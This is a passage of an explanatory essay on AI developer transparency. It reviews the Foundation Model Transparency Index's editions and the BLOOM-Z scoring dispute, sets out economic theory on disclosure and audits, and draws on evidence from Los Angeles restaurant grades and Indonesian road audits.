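# When transparency about AI models is useful: the role of outside experts, independent auditors and affected communities

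## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scorecard that rates AI companies on how much they tell the public about their most important models. Eight researchers at Stanford University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Princeton University published the first edition in October 2023. In section 2.2 of their paper, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) write that transparency is "not a panacea" and that more information about AI models will not necessarily make the digital world more just or equitable on its own. But they say transparency can help these models benefit society if it is combined with engagement of third-party experts, independent auditors and the communities that digital technologies directly affect.

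The passage is three sentences long and has no citations. The rest of the paper measures what companies publish, so it does not test the claim. The passage comes at the end of a list of five criticisms drawn from earlier writers, and it serves as the paper's answer to those criticisms.

They drew on danah boyd, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford for the objection that organisations often keep even their visible bad practices unless grassroots movements or governments press them to change. Other critics had accused large technology companies of transparency-washing, which means praising openness to draw attention away from their power and conduct. Companies can also game transparency by publishing what looks good instead of what outsiders could use. Calls for openness can serve surveillance, and detailed disclosure of training data can conflict with the privacy of the people in it. Publication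 may also reveal a company's trade secrets and so weaken its incentive to innovate.

Involving the three groups answers some of these criticisms better than others. An auditor can catch a hollow statement, and an organised community can apply pressure. Neither obviously helps protect privacy or trade secrets, unless the outsiders examine material that the public never sees. Governments are missing from the list of parties to engage, although the authors name government scrutiny as one of the two forces that make organisations change. In one of their own examples of successful intervention, a regulator, the US Federal Trade Commission, made the game company Epic Games pay $245 million over deceptive design.

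### Terms

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people adapt to many uses, such as chatbots and coding agents. Its developer is the company or group that trains it. Disclosure is a developer's release of information about its models or practices, either to everyone or to a limited audience. Transparency is the extent to which outsiders can learn how the developer builds, tests, releases and monitors its models. Some researchers also use the word for explaining why a model produced a particular output, a sense that Bommasani and colleagues set aside. Transparency also differs from openness, which means that anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

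An evaluation tests what a model does, while an audit checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Auditors may use evaluations, but they also read records, question staff and look at procedures. In an internal audit, the developer's employees do the checking, while in a commissioned audit, the developer hires an outside firm. An independent audit comes from a body with no stake in the result. A hired firm might qualify as independent if neither its fee nor its next contract depends on its findings.

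An outside expert is a researcher, journalist or engineer who studies a model on their own initiative, not as a commissioned auditor. Affected communities are people who bear the consequences of a model, whether or not they use it. They include the data workers who write or label training examples and the writers and artists whose work is in the training data.

### Three readings of the passage

Readers can take the claim in at least three ways, which need different evidence:

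- Necessity: disclosure achieves nothing unless experts, auditors and communities act on it.
- Sufficiency: disclosure together with the three groups is enough to make foundation models benefit society.
- Complementarity: disclosure and the work of the three groups each make the others worth more.

Let V(D) be the benefit of disclosure alone, V(G) the benefit of what the groups achieve without disclosure, and V(D, G) the benefit of both together, each measured against having neither. Necessity means that V(D) is zero. Sufficiency means that V(D, G) is high enough to count as benefiting society. Complementarity means that V(D, G) is greater than V(D) + V(G).

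One clear case of a company improving its conduct because of a published figure, without any expert, auditor or community involved, would refute the claim that these groups are necessary. The claim that they are sufficient would be refuted if the harm continued in even one case where all three were active. Complementarity is harder to refute or establish, because testing it requires comparing how the same kind of audit or campaign fares with and without disclosed material.

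In the 2023 wording, "can help" falls well short of claiming sufficiency, and "not necessarily" allows that disclosure sometimes works alone, so the claim is closest to complementarity. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Bommasani and colleagues lean towards necessity. They tell policymakers that transparency is useful only so far as somebody can act on the information, and that most of its benefit comes through changes in business practice. They also join the three groups with "and" without explaining whether one could substitute for another, such as a strong auditor for a silent community.

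### How the Index works

The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and each yes earns one point. One indicator is whether the developer discloses the wages of its data workers. In the first edition, 32 indicators concerned what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power), 33 concerned the model itself (its size, abilities, risks and safeguards), and 35 concerned what happens after release (distribution, usage rules, effects on society).

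For the 2023 edition, the researchers searched public documents on ten developers, scored each developer's flagship model and sent the developers the results for rebuttal. All ten replied, and eight contested particular scores. Six months later, the team asked companies to write their own reports instead. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers 14 developers on the same 100 indicators. In their reports, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

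By 2025 companies had become less willing to write transparency reports. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, records that seven of the 23 developers contacted agreed to write one, or 30 per cent, compared with 74 per cent the year before. The researchers compiled reports for six others themselves, using an AI agent to help search. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 89.4 per cent of them and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by an average of 9.71 points.

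| Edition | Developers | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Company reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven company reports, six by the researchers | 40.69 (often given as 40) | 95 |

### What the scores show

The fall from 58 to 40 is easy to misread because the criteria changed. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were reworked and nine stayed the same. Several became stricter. A broad description of a model's abilities could previously earn a point, but in 2025 the developer had to list the abilities it had specifically optimised. A few became easier. For example, companies now had to name only their five largest data sources of each kind. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by four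 members of the team, has a blunter title than its text, which includes a reminder to keep the change of criteria in mind.

The list of companies also changed. Four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, lowered the average with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. Among the nine companies in both editions, published scores fell by an average of about six points rather than 17, and even this smaller fall reflects changes in the questions as well as in the companies' conduct. Facts that a company once disclosed and later withheld are better evidence of a retreat from transparency. AI21 Labs put the size of its training data at 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2024 but gave no figure for its newer model in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but didn't name a supplier the following year.

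Scores vary widely between companies. In 2025 IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM had risen from 64 the year before, while Meta had fallen from 60 to 31. Wan and colleagues infer that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, because no industry-wide pressure could push two firms so far in opposite directions.

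Developers disclose least about training data, training compute (the computing power used to build a model), the use of their models after release, and the effects of that use. The 13 companies earned on average 15 per cent of the available points on the properties of training data, such as its size and languages, 25 per cent on usage data, 26 per cent on compute and 29 per cent on impact. Ten of them published nothing about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use involved in building their models, and only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. These gaps matter for the 2023 claim because an author who wonders whether a company trained on her books, or a town that shares its water supply with a data centre, needs this kind of information.

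The 2025 edition still seems to be the latest as of early December 2026. It has since been published in a journal as *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026), and the Brazilian news outlet Exame presented its results as current in mid-October in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The scores describe the flagship models of May 2025. Wan and colleagues expected later editions to show more disclosure about training data, because European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of that data.

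### The dispute over BLOOM-Z

*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023) criticised the Index's first edition in the month it was released, arguing in detail that the language model BLOOM-Z deserved a far higher score. BLOOM-Z came from BigScience, an open research collaboration that had made transparency one of its aims. The Index team scored the model under the name of Hugging Face, the company that hosts it, and ranked it second of ten, behind Meta. Lambert and three co-authors, who had all worked on BigScience or belonged to institutions that had, rescored the model at 87 per cent.

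Some of their complaints were about plain errors. For example, the scorers had marked the ownership of the project's computers as undisclosed, although the BLOOM-Z paper reports it. Other complaints were about questions that make no sense for a model people can download freely. Hugging Face cannot know what fraction of applications falls in each market sector without monitoring its users. The Index also gave points for disclosing the wages and locations of "data workers", who in this case were a small group of named individuals. The critics counted more than ten indicators that did not apply to such a model. GPT-4 received half the points for methods and for basic facts about the model, although OpenAI had openly declined to reveal its size, training data or training method. Lambert and his co-authors concluded that the Index measures how well a company documents a commercial service. For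 them, transparency in research means that others can inspect and reproduce the work.

They also used the "panacea" passage to criticize its authors, who in their view were not third-party experts, independent auditors or an affected community. This goes too far, since academics who score companies on their own initiative are outside experts in any ordinary sense. But the criticism has some merit, because the published procedure gives companies a right of reply and describes no similar step for data workers, artists or other affected people.

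The 87 per cent also calls for some caution, because people close to the project were marking its work. But two of the Index's authors, Bommasani and Longpre, had contributed to BigScience, so hostility to the project is unlikely to explain its marks.

Bommasani and colleagues had already explained in a footnote that they wanted to assess a company they could follow over time. The journal version, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025), *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, still scores Hugging Face for BLOOM-Z. Lambert reported that Longpre had privately acknowledged flaws and preferred doing something imperfect to doing nothing. Later changes met several of the objections. A developer that rents its computers and cannot learn their energy use can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. A developer can now claim that outsiders can reproduce a test only if the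 code and prompts are public. Lambert himself reviewed the 2025 indicators. The 2025 edition of the index also leaves out developers that are not companies, so research projects no longer face questions meant for businesses, but they are no longer part of the comparison either.

### What a high score leaves open

Companies earn points on the Index for publishing information, regardless of whether the practice behind it is good. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, a developer that pays data workers one cent an hour and discloses it earns the point for wages, while one that pays $20 an hour without disclosing it does not. In 2023, a company could even earn a point by stating explicitly that it did not share the relevant information.

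The method does not check whether a disclosure is true. IBM reported in 2025 that one of its Granite models had cost about $10 million to build, and earned the point by publishing the figure, without any inspection of its accounts. Lambert and his co-authors stress that outsiders cannot verify most of a developer's claims if it keeps the weights to itself.

No indicator measures whether anyone has used the published information, either. A few in the 2025 edition come close. They cover whether developers name the outsiders who tested a model before release, whether they have a policy on legal action against people who test it in good faith, and whether any third party has direct access to the training data. Stanford HAI identifies IBM as the only company that gives external bodies such as auditors this access, but IBM would earn the same point even if no auditor had ever looked at the data.

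## How does disclosure change what a company does?

For a published fact to change how a company behaves, somebody usually has to read it, act on it and give the company a reason to care. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, call this sequence an action cycle. They drew it from eighteen policies that make companies or public bodies publish particular facts, such as the toxic chemicals that a factory releases. The cycle has four links:

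1. The company releases information.
2. Customers, investors, workers or residents understand it.
3. They act differently because of it.
4. The company notices and changes its practices.

In their terms, a disclosure policy has effects once people change their behaviour because of the information, but it is effective only if the company's response then serves the policy's purpose. Their example is the nutrition label on a packet of cookies. If shoppers ignore the label, it has no effect. If they switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, or eat more of the healthier kind, the label has an effect but does nothing for heart disease. It is effective only if people end up with healthier diets.

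Fung and colleagues argue that people take in new information when it helps them get something they want, reaches them where they already make the decision, and is easy to understand. Most people settle for a decision that is good enough and won't look for more facts. From 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, where passers-by could read it at a glance. An online database of the same inspections would reach only diners who thought to search it.

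### Where the cycle breaks for a foundation model

The cycle can fail at the start because a law requires companies to publish facts that don't serve the law's aim. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the specification gap. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of generative AI to say whether their training data include copyrighted material. If a developer says yes, a novelist still doesn't know whether her own book is included. To find out, she would need what the paper calls membership access, which would let her submit a text and learn whether it is in the data. As of January 2026, no policy examined in the paper required this. She can't settle the question by experimenting with the model either, because a model can memorise a passage without ever reproducing it, and can also produce a passage word for word that was not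 in its training data.

Even relevant information may be hard to understand. A full account of where a model's data came from and how the developer filtered it would overwhelm most customers. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) question the assumption that seeing a system is enough to know how it works and how to govern it, and they describe ten limits of transparency as an ideal. For example, anyone can download the weights of BLOOM-Z, an open model, but they can't learn from reading billions of numbers whether the model gives bad medical advice.

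Ratings make information easier to take in, but Fung and colleagues point out that they give up some accuracy for simplicity and replace the reader's judgement with the rater's. The Index's score out of 100 is easy to compare, though the dispute over BLOOM-Z showed that the score depends heavily on the choice of questions.

Someone who understands a disclosure may still have no useful way to act on it. Most developers train on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who objects to the use of copyrighted books may not find a capable model that avoids them. An office worker uses whichever model their employer has bought. Data workers and people who live near a data centre may not be customers, so they cannot switch to a competitor. They need other ways to influence the company, such as through investors or organised political pressure, which Fung and colleagues also count as signals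 to a company.

Finally, the developer has to notice the signal and connect it with the disclosure. If subscriptions fall, managers may reasonably blame a rival's new release or a price rise. Delay makes the connection harder to see, and the 2025 Index was seven months out of date when it appeared.

A developer may respond to disclosure in a way that defeats its purpose. It could list thousands of data sources without saying which ones matter, or relabel its datasets instead of using less sensitive material. Shen and colleagues use the term "impact gap" for these evasions, readers' confusion and the lack of alternatives. They compare the evasions with the response to US rules on labelling sesame as an allergen, after which more products listed sesame as an ingredient because companies ran less risk by over-reporting it.

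Intermediaries can repair some of these links. Shen and colleagues want disclosure laws to serve journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can turn complicated records into something consumers can use. Fung and colleagues expect community groups to use lending data on behalf of residents, but warn that such groups may exaggerate for their own ends.

### Why silence ought to count against a company

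Some economic theory predicts that companies will disclose nearly everything even if no law or campaign pushes them to. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, which economists now call unravelling, in 1981.

Suppose three firms sell products of quality 20, 50 and 80. Buyers know these three numbers but not which firm is which, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A firm can prove its quality or stay silent, but it cannot lie. If all three stay silent, buyers expect the average and pay each of them 50. The best firm can gain 30 by proving that its quality is 80. Buyers then know that the two silent firms have qualities of 20 and 50, so they offer each of them 35, and the middle firm can gain 15 by disclosing. Buyers can then work out that the last silent firm has a quality of 20, so it earns the same whether it discloses or not.

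AI companies don't behave like this, as their low scores on the Index show. The argument depends on several assumptions that are often false in this industry.

Buyers learn from disclosure only if they can check what firms tell them. Suppose three firms sell products worth 80, 50 and 20. If buyers can't check, all three firms will claim a quality of 80, and buyers will pay each of them the average, 50. The best firm then earns 30 less than its product is worth, and the worst earns 30 more. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of research on disclosure rules, separates verifiable claims from unverifiable ones. A laboratory can test a restaurant's calorie counts. But if a doctor tells a patient that he is ideal for a clinical trial, nobody can realistically find out whether she believes it or wants the referral fee. AI developers make both kinds of claim. Outsiders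 with access to a model can repeat a published test, but that access won't show them what the model's data workers earned.

The argument also assumes that disclosure is free. If disclosing costs each firm 20, the best firm still discloses, because it keeps 60 and would get only 35 by staying silent. The middle firm would keep only 30 if it disclosed, which is less than 35, so it stays silent along with the worst. For an AI developer, the costs include lost trade secrets and, if it discloses training data, a greater risk of lawsuits.

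Readers must also assume the worst about a silent firm. If they treated every silent firm as average and paid it 50, the worst firm would gain 30 by hiding and the middle firm would gain nothing by disclosing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple game where one player chose whether to share private information with another, who then had to act. The informed players shared good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts for a single step. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, so the unravelling was incomplete.

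Jin and colleagues also asked players what they believed. The receivers acted in line with their beliefs, so their mistake was in what they believed. The informed players predicted the receivers' actions accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

The receivers made these mistakes when they did not get repeated feedback. People who read AI companies' reports are in much the same position, because they seldom learn later what a company left out. They also have to guess why the company left it out. A developer may leave a question blank because the answer is embarrassing or a trade secret, or because a lawyer advised caution. The Index helps a little by giving no point for a blank answer.

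### What an audit adds

Auditors can supply the verification that unravelling requires. The value of their approval depends on how often they pass models that ought to fail.

If 1,000 developers each claim that their model meets a standard, and only 700 of the models do, the claim doesn't help a reader tell which ones. The reader should be 70 per cent confident that any one model meets its standard, the same as before hearing the claim.

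Now let an independent auditor pass 95 per cent of the sound models and 20 per cent of the unsound ones. This auditor certifies 665 sound models and 60 unsound ones. The chance that a certified model is sound is

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.665 / 0.725, or about 92 per cent.

An auditor who depends on the developer's goodwill might pass just as many sound models but 90 per cent of the unsound ones. Certification would then raise confidence in a model only from 70 to 71 per cent.

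| Auditor | Sound models passed | Unsound models passed | Chance that a passed model is sound | Chance that a failed model is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 665 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 92% | 13% |
| Captive | 665 of 700 | 270 of 300 | 71% | 54% |

The figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies whatever share of models is sound. A pass multiplies the odds that a model is sound by the ratio of the pass rate for sound models to the pass rate for unsound ones. That ratio is 4.75 for the independent auditor and about 1.06 for the captive one. If only 300 of the 1,000 models were sound, a pass from the independent auditor would raise the probability that a model is sound from 30 to 67 per cent.

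A captive audit does the most harm when readers mistake it for an independent one. They would expect about one in twelve certified models to be unsound, when in fact more than one in four are. Critics call it audit washing when an organisation uses a weak or captive audit to look accountable.

Developers can also get round a strict auditor by choosing which results to publish. Suppose each developer may commission up to three audits and publish only a pass. If the auditors make their errors independently, an unsound model has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once, and the probability that a certified model is sound falls from 92 per cent to 83 per cent.

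Customers have little reason to pay for these checks themselves. Loewenstein and colleagues explain that once one buyer pays for information and avoids a bad product, others can copy the decision for free. Markets therefore tend to produce too little such information.

### When honesty pays

The prospect of an audit may also change what a developer claims in the first place. Let p be the chance that somebody detects a misstatement, F the penalty that follows, including lost customers, and G the gain from making it. Honesty pays when

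p × F > G.

Suppose a false claim about safety is worth $10 million to a developer. If the independent auditor checks every model, the probability of detection, p, is 0.8, and a penalty above $12.5 million is enough to deter the lie. Under the captive auditor, p is 0.1, so the penalty must exceed $100 million. If the independent auditor can check only one model in twenty, p falls to 0.04 and the penalty must exceed $250 million, which a small company might be unable to pay. If detection carries no penalty, even a perfect auditor gives the developer no reason to tell the truth.

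Many disclosure laws fall short on both p and F, which Shen and colleagues call the enforcement gap. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no common format for what developers publish. California's general law on unfair competition, which would probably apply, carries civil penalties of at most $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff must show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, which is harder than showing that the developer used her work. The European Union has a common template and much larger fines, but governments employ few AI specialists who could tell whether a disclosure is true.

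A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books gives plaintiffs a reason to sue, so it may prefer to break the disclosure law and pay the smaller penalty. In the formula, G includes the cost of the lawsuits it avoids.

Food labels, which advocates of AI disclosure often take as their model, have not always been accurate. Shen and colleagues report that in random samples from 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008 the agency obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

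### Who can demand an answer

Somebody also has to impose the penalties. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In his view, transparency is not enough, because publishing something does not mean that a forum will examine it.

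Both the obligation and the consequences can be informal, and bad publicity may be a sufficient consequence. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

A transparency report on a developer's website fails this test if nobody has standing to question it. The Index comes closer to passing, since its researchers hear the companies' replies before they publish a judgement. But the companies have no duty to take part, and if one refuses, the researchers can only publish a low score.

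Bovens also separates accountability from participation. Artists who attend a developer's workshop before it trains a model have participated, but they can hold the developer to account only if they can later demand an explanation, judge the answer and expect consequences.

Auditors can examine information on the public's behalf. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, call this indirect accountability and distinguish it from direct accountability, in which citizens see the information themselves. They defend both, but after reviewing 16 sets of guidelines on AI in government, they want more clarity about what auditors are entitled to and the purpose of their audits.

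In their account, the person who answers must be both willing and able to give good reasons. They imagine a public official who uses software to rank job applicants. She honestly says the ranking seemed the fairest guide she had, but she was poorly trained and doesn't know the software is unsuited to this post. If applicants can question her but not her managers or the software's developer, her honest answer is of little use to them. A government agency that builds a service on a foundation model could leave the public in the same position, because the agency may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model.

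### Disclosure without an audience

In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue that there can be no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience. Even if they are right, companies might still improve their conduct when nobody is paying attention. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive it but a significant effect on those who must provide it.

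A manager who has to publish an embarrassing figure may fix the problem first, even if hardly anyone would have read the report. Loewenstein and colleagues call this the telltale heart effect, a name that recalls Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who confesses because he thinks the police can hear his victim's heart beating under the floor. Based on the evidence available in 2014, they expected calorie labels to change what restaurants offer more than what diners order.

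If developers react this way, disclosure has some value even without experts, auditors or communities, and the 2023 claim is false if it means that disclosure is useful only with them. But a manager who fears exposure must believe that somebody might look. Bovens allows for this when he says that accountability also works through prevention and anticipation. It is unclear how long the fear would last if nobody ever questioned the company's reports.

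Shame also works best when a company has to report a figure, can't easily fake it and knows what counts as a bad one. Most of the Index covers voluntary disclosure, so a company can skip the embarrassing questions. For many facts about foundation models, there is also no agreement on what counts as a bad result. For example, a developer that discloses how much of its training data came from other AI models has no obvious reason to be ashamed of the figure.

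Disclosure may make conduct worse. Loewenstein and colleagues warn of moral licensing, in which an adviser who has told a client about a conflict of interest then feels free to act on it. Their examples are doctors, accountants and investment advisers, but a developer that has published a long list of its model's dangers might also feel free to release the model.

Loewenstein and colleagues give an example that supports both sides of the argument, a US rule that requires employers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals in the workplace. They cite the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund, who observed that the rule seems to have influenced employers' decisions more than employees', as the telltale heart effect would predict. She also observed that it had more impact where a union could interpret the information and act on it.

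## What did disclosure, audits and participation achieve in other fields?

Researchers have tested disclosure, audits and public participation more rigorously in restaurants, road projects and health clinics than at AI companies. In the best studies, they measured something that the organisation under scrutiny did not report itself, such as hospital admissions or the depth of gravel in a road. Two of the most celebrated early successes looked much weaker after other researchers collected more data.

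### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had been inspecting restaurant kitchens for years before a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty ones in November 1997. A month later, the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to put A, B and C grades in restaurant windows, starting in January 1998.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie combined every hygiene inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 with tax data on the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants and records of hospital admissions across California. They estimated that the grades raised inspection scores by about five per cent. Before 1998 a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in five per cent more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent.

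The fall in hospital admissions was the most important result, since scores might have risen only because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could drive customers away. Jin and Leslie used the hospital data to argue that kitchens had become cleaner.

Their result became the standard example of disclosure that works, and Fung and colleagues used restaurant grades as a model for other policies. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, including Seattle and South Korea, later adopted their own grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of the public debates over these decisions.

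Ho and his co-authors initially believed the result. They began to doubt it while planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in and around Seattle, when they calculated that hospital admissions for food poisoning were too few and too erratic to reliably show even a 20 per cent drop. They then gathered hospital records from 1983 to 2009, data on laboratory-confirmed illnesses from 1990 to 2015, and data on salmonella cases going back to 1964.

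Jin and Leslie had compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of grades = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before).

The answer is right only if illness would have followed the same path in both places without the grades, and longer records showed that it would not have. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history peaked in Southern California around 1994 but largely missed Northern California. The main cause seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Cases were already falling when Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, and they kept falling after the grades appeared. They fell just as far in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

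| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles County | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found an apparent effect of the same size. They also found that the model, which used digestive illnesses that do not come from food as a second comparison, wrongly assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Foodborne admissions there fell while the others rose. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, foodborne admissions had dropped by about 17 per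 cent in both places and the effect of the grades was close to zero.

Jin and Leslie stood by their original conclusion in a reply with the same title, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They still found a pronounced decline relative to central and northern California, though not relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested this might be because the Los Angeles rule had improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

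Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, gave several reasons to doubt that the Los Angeles grades had reduced illness across Southern California. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. The supposed benefit appeared at full strength across the whole region in the first three months of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most of the 20,000 or more restaurants in Los Angeles, let alone influenced kitchens in other counties. An outbreak that spread through the regional egg supply explains the pattern far better. By this stage Jin and Leslie had accepted the correction to the model, and both sides agreed that the effect of the grades was hard to isolate.

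Nobody in this exchange overturned the findings on scores and revenue, so diners probably did notice the grades, and restaurants probably did try to get better ones. But without the reported fall in illness, there is no longer good evidence that cleaner kitchens, rather than more lenient inspectors, raised the scores.

Results from New York City are more favourable. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) described a study that linked the city's grades to fewer infections, and reported that 35 per cent more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. That figure has the same weakness as the Los Angeles scores, because it comes from the inspectors. Ho had earlier concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the grades to be reliable.

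Other public ratings have had mixed results. Ho and colleagues cite research in which report cards led patients to choose better nursing homes, but the effect was minimal. Report cards on heart surgery seem to have done more harm than good, because hospitals became choosier about which patients they treated.

### What happened when the checks stopped

Public inspectors issued the restaurant grades, but American food companies write their own nutrition labels. The US Food and Drug Administration found many errors in the labels it sampled in 1994. Even so, according to Shen and colleagues, both the agency and the Department of Agriculture later gave up random checks and in practice left the accuracy of labels to the companies.

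Private lawsuits have not filled the gap. Under federal law, competitors can sue over a misleading label but shoppers cannot. POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola for overstating how much pomegranate juice was in one of its drinks, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own claims that pomegranate juice prevents disease. Competitors have the expertise to spot false claims and a commercial reason to challenge them, but they will choose the cases that help their own sales.

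This evidence shows that a disclosure rule can survive for decades after the government stops verifying what companies disclose. It doesn't show what labels would achieve with regular checks, because no one randomly assigned inspections to some foods and not others.

In England, the national government replaced formal audits of local councils with a requirement to publish datasets, which came with little explanation. Ferry and Eckersley found that this weakened accountability, according to *SoK*, a review of technologies for transparency (Hicks, 2023). Residents had more data but had lost the professionals who used to examine it. The researchers also say that publishing records can help people get round official auditors who are corrupt.

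### Audits and public meetings in Indonesia

The best direct comparison of auditors and communities is *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), a randomised trial in 608 villages on Java, Indonesia, that were about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's annual budget. The money came in three instalments. Before receiving the second and third, the local project team had to explain its spending at an open meeting, and those attending had to approve the account.

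All the villages therefore already had disclosure and some public scrutiny. Olken tested how much an auditor or a larger audience would add. In the first section's terms, the trial measures the gap between V(D, G) and V(D), but it cannot show what auditors or villagers would have achieved without the accounts.

In 283 villages, the project team learned before construction that the government's audit agency would certainly examine its work. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4 per cent. The auditors would inspect the road and the records, then read out their findings at a village meeting.

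Olken separately assigned about two-thirds of the villages to a campaign for wider participation. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, so a village head can fill the room with supporters. The researchers had 300 or 500 invitations distributed in each of these villages, enough for about half the households. In half of these villages, an anonymous comment form came with the invitation, and a member of the research team summarised the answers at the meeting.

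To measure corruption, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken used these figures to estimate what each road had cost, then compared that with the village's accounts. Because some sand blows away even on an honest project, he also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

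| Treatment | Share of road spending missing without it | Share missing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain government audit | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations to meetings | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% |

The audits cut missing spending by about eight percentage points, or nearly a third. That estimate covers the roads alone. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and falls to 4.8 points in one of Olken's alternative calculations. The estimate is statistically stronger, at about nine points, when he includes the culverts and retaining walls that villages built along with the roads. The small differences in the villages with invitations or comment forms could easily be due to chance.

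The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself. Auditors visited some villages during construction and the others only after Olken's engineers had finished measuring, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Olken estimated that each audit cost $335 and that the net benefit to society was about $250 per village, mainly because roads with more rock last longer.

Even so, nearly a fifth of the money was missing in villages that were certain to face an audit. The auditors found a problem in 90 per cent of these villages, but it was usually procedural. In 38 per cent, the team had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and in 17 per cent it lacked receipts. Such faults are suspicious but rarely enough for a prosecution. In the formula from the previous section, the chance of an inspection had risen to one, but the expected penalty stayed low.

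Elections could raise that penalty. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken's estimates imply that audits reduced missing spending to about 6 per cent. This is the trial's best evidence that auditors and communities strengthen each other, since auditors supplied the evidence and voters could punish the head. But the result covers only some of the villages, and Olken did not randomly assign which heads faced re-election.

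The auditors did not check who worked on the road, and in audited villages relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get a paid job on it. The average for all households was 30 per cent. Olken thinks these jobs were probably a substitute for theft, though he could not rule out that officials hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

### Why more participation achieved so little

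The invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent, and the number of ordinary villagers, as opposed to officials and local notables, rose from 16 to 29 per meeting. Villagers returned an average of 140 completed comment forms before each meeting. Corruption came up more often, but still rarely, and only 3 per cent of all meetings ended in a serious step such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back.

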